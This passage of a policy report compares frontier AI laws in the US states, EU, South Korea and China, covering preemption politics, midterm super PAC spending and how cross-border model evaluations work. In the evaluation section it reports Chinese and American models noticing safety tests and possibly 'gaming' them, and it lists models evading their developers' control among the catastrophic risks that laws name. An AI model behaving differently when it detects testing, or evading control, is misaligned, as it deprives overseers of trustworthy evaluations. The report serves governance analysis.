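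### The dispute over overriding state law

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has caused more conflict in Washington than any safety duty. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their main budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026).

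That vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Even Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed the moratorium, voted to drop it after a compromise collapsed. The moratorium would also have affected state laws on many subjects, including children's safety and the imitation of musicians' voices. Republican senators worried about these at least as much as about catastrophic risk, so the vote was not specifically about frontier models.

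Trump took up the idea again that November. *Donald Trump Thinks China Can Beat US in the AI Race* (International Business Times UK, 2025) quotes a post in which he asked for one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes and accused some states of trying to build diversity policies into AI. That accusation made preemption part of an existing party dispute, much as Jacobson and colleagues would predict. His December order then threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with getting several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to repeal or narrow legislation, though it didn't stop the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

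Utah and Texas had Republican governments at the time, and Republicans have put up some of the most determined resistance to the White House. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that the administration told Republicans in Utah it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed preemption and tried and failed to pass an AI "bill of rights". Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's *AI Action Plan*, told Politico that Republican voters generally don't accept that no regulation is best. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that favours regulation, likewise found in *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies.

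Ordinary voters have weaker views about which level of government should act. Annenberg found that 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to lead, while 15% of each party preferred the states. About a third of all respondents weren't sure. Someone who wants Washington to lead could still support letting states add their own rules.

In Congress, members of both parties have proposed federal safety duties in exchange for preempting state law. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act". The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the draft would apply the approach of the three state laws nationally. Developers would report their safety measures and incidents to the director of CAISI, CAISI would license independent organisations to audit developers, and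 the act would override other state law. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has a large rival proposal, which the Institute for Family Studies (2026) lists among several that differ significantly.

A Democrat and a Republican can accept every safety duty in the Obernolte–Trahan draft and still disagree about whether to pass it. If states could set stricter rules than the federal ones, California could keep its own, and companies would still face different laws in different states. If states couldn't, companies would follow one set of rules, but a state couldn't respond to a new danger until Congress did. Someone who expects Congress to be slow, or expects the other party to run the federal regulator, has good reason to oppose a ban on stricter state rules even if the current federal duties seem fine.

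### The White House and Mythos

Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The order had required developers to share the results of safety tests on the most powerful models. Trump did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026 (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026).

The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model largely prompted that order. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, as saying the administration was studying an order that would allow the release of models with major security implications only once "they've been proven safe". That would have amounted to a licensing requirement. The June order instead made early government access voluntary. The administration was less hesitant to restrict foreigners, and on 12 June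 it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

Mythos made frontier AI a matter of national security, which changed what a Republican administration would consider. Officials already know how to think about hacking, and they could take the threat seriously without adopting anyone's views on runaway AI. But the order stopped well short of compulsory review, so a single alarming model had limited political effect.

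By September Trump sounded hostile again. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and described efforts against AI as a conspiracy that pleased only China. He also said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. Rahm Emanuel, a former Democratic congressman and White House chief of staff, had already used Amodei's essay to accuse Trump of having "nodded off again". Both men were arguing about competence, as Stokes expected politicians to do on a valence issue. But according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, Trump also told an industry conference that month that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax. Someone who believes that denies there is a shared harm to prevent.

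On 29 September Trump signed an accord with OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. He called this self-policing, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. It showed that the White House would endorse some of the same practices that states had written into law, provided they stayed voluntary.

The midterm elections moved Trump a little further. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that, when asked on CBS's *60 Minutes* whether America should accept AI's risks to beat China, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and that he was open to working with Democrats on them. He did not specify any, and he ruled out regulation that would leave the United States far behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. In fact, Chinese law controls AI systems quite tightly, though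 mostly for political reasons. But his answer suggests that whether he accepts a safety rule will depend partly on what he believes Beijing is doing.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections) fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants a single set of light national rules that overrides state laws. Its main backers include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so neither treated its cause as belonging to one party.

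Estimates of total spending vary by source. Stan cites a tracker's count of $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports more than $63 million from Public First, by the group's own figures, and at least $54 million from Leading the Future. For comparison, Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election.

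The largest contest was a June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he lost. Leading the Future could reasonably call this a success, and other legislators may have taken it as a warning. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat didn't go to an opponent of regulation.

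Both networks became more cautious after that. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. One large exception was South Carolina, where PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

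Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). These rates don't measure the effect of the money, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. The loss in South Carolina doesn't show that Leading the Future's support was harmful either, since Democrats did well almost everywhere. Measuring the effect would require knowing how similar candidates did without the spending, and nobody has published a convincing comparison.

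Candidates didn't always agree with the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

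AI mattered to voters, but not mainly because of frontier safety. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. The two subjects are hard to separate in such a question. A voter angry about electricity bills or a nearby data centre may have no opinion about testing models for bioweapons risks, so Democrats who won on that anger don't necessarily have a mandate for such tests.

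The election also gave the parties a clearer reason to diverge. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who campaigned against technology companies and now promise subpoenas, while Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. If voters come to see AI companies as Republican allies, Republican politicians may find it harder to support legal duties on those companies, even duties that their own voters like. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which for now limits what one party can do. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but a federal safety law will still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

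### A word that became partisan

The American and British governments both removed "safety" from the names of their testing institutes in 2025. The American change was plainly political. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it, he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. To many Republicans, "AI safety" had come to include policing what models say about race or politics.

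The renamed American institute has nevertheless expanded its earlier work. The three testing agreements it signed in 2026 added to existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS. CSIS also counts 55 uses of the word "security" in the *AI Action Plan*, which calls for better evaluation of frontier models and more research on controlling them. Republican officials can evidently support a good deal of safety work when it is called something else.

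In Britain, the change was partly substantive, because ministers narrowed the institute's remit when they renamed it. The narrower remit is closer to the kind of safety that is easiest to agree on.

### Parties in Britain and the EU

Britain's Conservative government founded the institute in 2023, and Labour kept it and renamed it after taking office. The Conservatives had preferred to wait before introducing binding regulation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised it for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but in office Labour also waited. By the end of 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians, including Conservative and Labour peers, had backed a campaign for binding rules. The division is therefore less between the two main parties than between other parliamentarians and ministers, who have to weigh growth and relations with Washington.

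The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The main centre-right, centre-left, liberal and Green groups all supported it. The vote covered the entire act, so it doesn't show what members thought of the rules on frontier models in particular. Voters may divide more along left–right lines. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens, like American Democrats, were more likely than other voters to favour moderating what AI systems produce, including for safety. But moderating output is closely related to the American dispute about speech and bias, and views on it may not match views on testing AI models for bioweapons risks.

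The most serious European dispute about frontier rules was between governments. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for developers of general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France then had a centrist government, Germany a coalition led by Social Democrats, and Italy a right-wing government. They had little in common politically, but France and Germany had young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that they hoped would compete with American ones. The three governments accepted binding rules that December, after negotiators reserved the strictest duties for the most powerful models.

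## What frontier AI laws share and where their scope differs

The EU's compromise of December 2023 set light duties for developers of all general-purpose models and stricter ones for developers of the most powerful models. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have since passed laws that also single out the most powerful models. These laws require many of the same things, but they differ in which developers they cover and which harms those developers must look for.

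### The duties that recur

CSIS recorded which duties appeared in each of nine texts. Six are American state bills: California's SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that were still pending in June 2026. The seventh is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The other two are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, and a framework that Anthropic proposed to lawmakers.

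All nine texts call for the developer to write a safety framework, publish it (with redactions if necessary), assess the risks of its models, and take measures to reduce those risks. All but Anthropic's proposal also call for security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft. CSIS concluded that the texts agree on how to govern a frontier model but differ in which companies, models, risks and harms they cover.

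The laws do agree, but calling their agreement a "global baseline" overstates it. The comparison includes no Chinese or Korean law, and two-thirds of the sample comes from American states that were copying each other.

The four duties also differ more in substance than their labels suggest. For example, each of the three state laws requires a large developer to publish its framework on its own website. Under the Code, according to a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the developer sends its framework to the EU's AI Office and has to publish only a summary, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Researchers in the EU may therefore learn more about a developer's safety plans from the framework it publishes for California than from the summary it publishes under the Code.

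A more important difference is who decides how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in a framework how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as the capabilities it would treat as dangerous, its safeguards, its cybersecurity and its own internal use of the model, but doesn't define how much risk is too much. Once the developer publishes the framework, it must comply with it, and California can fine it for violations. The Code also lets developers draft their own frameworks, but it adds a step with no counterpart in California. Before a signatory puts a model on the European market, it must send the AI Office a report justifying why the remaining risks are acceptable, and the AI Office can find that justification unconvincing.

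### Three state laws with nearly the same text

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, has two tiers. The lower tier covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adapt a model after its main training run. These developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. They may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

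The upper tier covers developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. The law's fines apply only to this tier, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

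SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its size and its cause. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The model must have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
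- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight leaves a gap. If a criminal gang used a model to find flaws in a power grid's software and then directed the attack itself, the attack would apparently fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. The EU's Code lists offensive hacking without this condition. California's legislators wrote their definition before Mythos, whose ability to find vulnerabilities alarmed the White House partly because people could exploit what it found. But Illinois kept the same condition in a bill it finished in June 2026.

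New York's law resembles California's because legislators replaced most of its earlier version, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes. The earlier version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, whereas the final one uses California's test. California's law opens by praising the state's universities and AI's promise for "wildfire forecasting and prevention". New York's amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) opens with almost the same praise, including the mention of wildfires.

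Some differences remain. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write further rules. Large developers must file a statement that names their main owners and pay the office's costs. However, New York omitted the whistleblower protections that California and Illinois included.

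Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) likewise describes the Illinois law as closely modelled on the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Its main addition is a yearly outside audit of whether a large developer has followed the required procedures.

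Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all of them. That seems right for the largest companies, which have little reason to prepare a separate safety framework for each state.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to METR. CSIS says it applies from January 2027, but that is when the state's agencies owe their first annual reports. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties start a year later.

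### Thresholds, harms and penalties compared

The table compares the American laws with the European, Korean and Chinese rules. The figures for Illinois's fines come from Carahsoft, a technology vendor that summarises legislation for government customers.

| Law | Who must comply | Risks it names | Size of harm | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes; loss of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
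| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers above 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions in both directions | The same kinds of weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation | "Significant impact", with no number | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
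| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers above 10^26 FLOP that meet further conditions | No fixed list | No number | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026; fines after a grace period |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public, whatever the compute | Mostly prohibited content, discrimination and infringement of rights | No number | Fines under other laws; suspension of the service | August 2023 |

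The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower than the American one and more flexible. The AI Office can exempt a model above 10^25 or add a smaller one that it considers dangerous. California's legislators considered and dropped a weaker version of this power, which would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers but required a new law to do so. Flexibility matters because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. Governor Newsom made this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could create a false sense of security.

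Harmful manipulation is the one risk that the Code names and the state laws leave out. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show the AI Office in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties.

According to CSIS, the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law. But the state laws are broader in one respect, because they apply once training has begun and require large developers to manage the risks of models they use only internally. The EU duties apply only if a developer puts a model on the EU market or plans to. A company that used a very capable model only for its own research in California could therefore have to send the state regular risk summaries without having any EU duties for that model.

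South Korea's act left the compute threshold to a government decree, which set it at 10^26 and added conditions about how advanced the model is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights. Developers of such models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report on these measures to the science ministry. The act doesn't require them to publish a safety framework. The maximum fine is also negligible for these developers.

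Chinese law differs more fundamentally, because it regulates services and what they produce. The interim measures of 2023 apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in China, and they exempt research that the public can't use. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a 2024 standard from the committee TC260, providers should test their systems with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the pass mark is 90% for sampled answers. China therefore has a numerical standard that a system must meet before release, which the American laws lack, but the test questions mostly concern forbidden content and hardly address severe harm.

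In China, severe risks appear mainly in documents that developers can choose to follow. The national safety framework of September 2025 is guidance. The framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI resembles Western companies' frameworks quite closely, with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, also signed the Seoul commitments. None of these uses a legal compute threshold, so China would have to adopt a new kind of rule to follow Waslekar's suggestion that countries could agree on 10^26 to 10^27.

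### Two models and two developers

The rule of thumb for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) shows how much the thresholds matter. Consider two models:

- A model with 200 billion parameters learns from 30 trillion tokens: 6 × 2×10^11 × 3×10^13 = 3.6×10^25 FLOP.
- A model with 1 trillion parameters learns from 40 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^12 × 4×10^13 = 2.4×10^26 FLOP.

Suppose every law in the table is fully in force, and the developer offers the model in all these places and earns either $300 million or $3 billion a year.

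| Model and developer's revenue | EU safety duties | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | South Korean safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6×10^25 FLOP, $300 million | All | None | None |
| 3.6×10^25 FLOP, $3 billion | All | None | None |
| 2.4×10^26 FLOP, $300 million | All | Basic duties only, with no fines | All, if the model meets the other conditions |
| 2.4×10^26 FLOP, $3 billion | All | All | All, if the model meets the other conditions |

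China's rules apply in the same way in all four cases, because they depend on whether the public can use the service.

If a company with $3 billion in revenue released a model in the United States that was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, none of the three laws there would require a safety framework, a risk assessment or an incident report. Releasing the same model in Europe would trigger every duty for models with systemic risk. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put about fifteen models in this range and only three above it (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5).

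CSIS inferred that SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI, while METR counts Google and Anthropic among the companies that the state laws govern. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, and a list of models with public estimates can easily miss some that exceed the threshold. A developer knows its own figure, but a citizen may not be able to find out whether a law covers a particular model.

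The rule of thumb also estimates only the main training run, whereas the state laws count reinforcement learning and other later training too. They would cover the smaller model if its developer used another 6.4×10^25 operations on such training, nearly 1.8 times as much as on the main run. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion per token, its training compute would fall to 1.2×10^25, which exceeds only the EU's threshold.

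The penalties differ as much as the thresholds. For the developer with $3 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is 3% of revenue, or $90 million. California's is $1 million per violation, about 0.03% of revenue. For the developer with $300 million, 3% would be $9 million, so the EU's €15 million limit applies instead, while California can't fine that developer under SB 53.

### Shared terms in American, Chinese and European documents

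Since CSIS left China out, some of the best evidence on how far the overlap extends comes from a comparison of policy documents. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. The researchers read them in the original languages and collected 430 quotations that discussed a risk or a way of governing AI. They then rated the overlap between the two countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

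A comparison of Chinese and American documents found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. Both countries are concerned about unreliable systems, stolen model weights and help with chemical or biological weapons. But Chinese documents tended to treat weapons as a kind of forbidden content. One Chinese testing body, for example, put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography. American documents focused on how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could already do with the internet. A model that refuses to name a toxic chemical could pass a test for forbidden content and still be able to help someone who knows what to ask for.

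Agreement was weaker on what to do about the risks. Overlap was moderate on evaluations and external auditing but weak on risk assessment and information disclosure. The last two are among the four duties in CSIS's baseline, so the baseline may not extend to China.

The study's limits could skew its result in either direction. Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, before China issued guidance on loss of control, and many of the American quotations come from the Biden order that Trump later revoked. They also excluded state laws, which now contain the American duties. Two researchers rated each overlap using their own judgement and settled disagreements by discussion, without formally measuring how often they agreed.

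*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Guo and Zhang counted which terms appeared in the same 15-word window as "safety" in official texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. For Chinese texts they used *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Their score is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always appear together. The word most closely tied to safety was "health" in the EU (0.52), "robustness" in the United States (0.38) and "stability" in China (0.24).

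Guo and Zhang infer that the three governments regulate different things under one name. On their account, the EU certifies a product, the United States improves the performance of a system, and China protects social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think technical adjustments can't overcome it.

These counts only weakly support that conclusion. In the American texts, "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, which a single use of the word would produce if the window moves one word at a time. The European result rests on far more text, but "health, safety and fundamental rights" is a stock phrase in the AI Act, and it mostly reflects the Act's rules for high-risk products. The rules for frontier models are a small part of the Act. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do, so the paper can't show that enforcement diverges.

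A Chinese regulator and a Californian one could both report that a model had passed its safety assessment and mean almost unrelated things. But governments can agree on specific risks. California's definition of a catastrophic risk and the EU's list of risks both include help with biological weapons, whatever else each government means by "safety".

### Why the rules resemble each other

Governments with different priorities have adopted the same duties, but they didn't work independently. CSIS calls the process coevolution and traces it to people, companies and earlier texts that several legislatures had in common. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence that the duties suit all of these governments than independent agreement would be.

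Some of the same experts were involved in efforts to regulate AI in both California and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and a co-author of the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. Many of the same civil society organisations also took part, some funded by the same philanthropists.

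The companies overlapped even more, because so few can afford to train frontier models. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views to legislators and officials in each jurisdiction. They had started writing safety frameworks before any law required it. SB 53's opening findings mention this and cite inconsistency in the voluntary reports as a reason to make them compulsory. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found companies' frameworks aligned closely with the measures in the Code.

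The state laws are similar mostly because other states copied California. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois used it as one. CSIS thinks the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which legislators elsewhere moved quickly towards it once companies had accepted it.

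European influence is harder to establish. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan follows the same template as the AI Act. Both define the product and who is responsible for it, require a check before it reaches the market, and make the company report serious incidents. But product-safety law usually works this way in both America and Europe, so the similarity doesn't show that either side borrowed from the other. The comparison also fits the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems better than its rules for general-purpose models, as the center partly concedes.

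CSIS doubts that Europe exported its approach. If anything, it thinks the US influenced Europe, since the Biden order of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold while the EU's negotiators were still working on theirs. The order is no longer in force, but three state laws use the same threshold.

Given this history, fewer governments have independently endorsed the common duties than the number of laws would suggest. The three state laws, all passed by Democratic-controlled legislatures, count as little more than one independent decision. The European and American texts are more independent of each other, though they drew on the same small group of experts and companies.

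SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this requirement. New York also dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases, and both California and New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation. Industry opposed these provisions, which helps explain why the agreement does not extend to them. The requirements that survived are mostly practices that leading developers already said they followed. Agreement on that basis may not last if a government asks developers for something expensive.

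The shared procedure is useful in practice even though the laws have common origins, because a developer can write one framework for all three states and adapt it for the AI Office. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they take account of international standards. From January 2027, a California agency must advise each year on updating the thresholds, considering, among other things, those that other authorities use. If an international standard for safety frameworks emerged, it could enter American practice without new legislation.

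Jurisdictions have barely begun to accept compliance with one another's rules. California and New York may let a developer follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of their own if that rule is at least roughly as strict. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the Illinois law, would have accepted a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. None of the three state laws has a similar provision for developers that comply with European or Korean law.

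### Whether the shared minimum is too weak

A critic could accept all of this and reply that the common duties are common because they ask for so little. CSIS itself calls them the minimum that the various parties could accept, and it cites three groups that graded companies' safety practices:

- The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as help with biological or cyber terrorism.
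- Project Midas, which tracks the Seoul commitments, gave Anthropic a B− and other leading developers a C or worse.
- SaferAI rated companies' risk management as weak or very weak, with a top score of 34%.

These ratings are fairly damning evidence about voluntary promises, but weaker evidence about the laws. The 2025 index predates SB 53. All three groups also grade companies against their own view of good practice, which is stricter than what any statute requires, so a company could score 34% and still comply fully with California law.

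Because each developer sets its own danger thresholds, a cautious company takes on more legal risk than a careless one. If one developer promises to withhold any model that helps novices create a virus and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures", the first can be fined for releasing such a model and the second probably can't. SB 53 also lets a large developer relax its published framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

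The laws go further than voluntary promises. A company can now be fined for ignoring its published framework or misleading the public about its risks. In California, employees who manage these risks can report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Publishing the frameworks also lets outsiders see which developers have promised less and ask why. How well these measures work is still unknown. From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of reported incidents and employee disclosures. Illinois's audits, which will check whether developers followed their own procedures, don't begin until 2028.

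The shared minimum clearly doesn't include a way to stop a dangerous release. CSIS gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic released on a restricted basis, consistent with its Seoul commitments. In April 2026, no authority could have compelled that restriction, and another company might have decided differently. Since August, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market if the developer fails to deal with a serious risk. None of the three state laws gives officials a similar power over a model that a developer has tested, reported on and decided to release.

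## Model evaluation across borders

The American and European frontier laws all expect developers to assess risks, which in practice means testing what their models can do. If governments accepted each other's test results, a developer could take one government test instead of several, and a country with no testers of its own could use someone else's findings. This would work only if two teams testing the same model got roughly the same answer, which even friendly governments running easy tests have found difficult.

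### How an evaluation works

Testers start by choosing a threat and working out how a model could contribute to it. For cyberattacks, they might ask whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and for chemical weapons, how much a model adds to what a novice could do without it, which specialists call uplift. Countries can differ here, since many Chinese tests treat weapons as forbidden content. Even governments that cooperate closely haven't settled whether every evaluation needs an explicit theory of how a capability would lead to harm, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

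The next step is writing the tasks, and their wording matters a good deal. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Chinese model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten exercises in developing an attack that stated no bad purpose. A country that ran only the first test would think the model's safeguards were fairly good. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports a similar problem in chemistry. CAISI and Scale AI wrote 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and most models answered even when they recognised a possible harmful use.

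Testers also have to decide whether to use public tasks, which a model may have seen in training. On benchmarks that the Chinese company DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran its own set, which included two non-public benchmarks, and found V4 Pro closer to a model released eight months earlier, so the choice of tasks shifted the estimate by about six months.

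Testers' access determines which version of a model they can evaluate. When CAISI compared the capabilities of American models and GLM-5.2, it used versions of the American models without their usual filters on dangerous requests. Testers normally need the developer's cooperation to get such versions. A foreign institute with only the public version would probably get more refusals and report lower capabilities. GLM-5.2's weights were public, so CAISI could run the model on its own servers. It used a compressed version because the developer, Z.ai, seemed to serve that version to customers, and it checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

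Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability with better prompts, software tools and more tokens. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower. A model may also behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. Two teams could therefore get different results just because one wrote a more convincing scenario.

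Scoring is the fifth step. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI performed on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of an attack, and Kimi K3 scored 32%. But it never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A team that gave no partial credit would have reported Kimi K3's score as zero. Scores also vary slightly between runs or setups. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one later that month.

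Testers then compare the score with a threshold, and governments have no common one. Kimi K3 also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it would meet a threshold of "can do this at all" but fall well short of "usually succeeds". Luck matters with so few attempts. If the model's true success rate is 10%, all ten attempts would fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so a second team could easily have run the same test and reported that Kimi K3 could not complete the attack.

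Governments that agree on a model's evaluation score and the threshold may still respond differently because they have different powers. The European Commission could order a developer to restrict a dangerous model in the EU. American officials would have to persuade the developer or use a law written for another purpose, such as export controls.

### The network of government institutes

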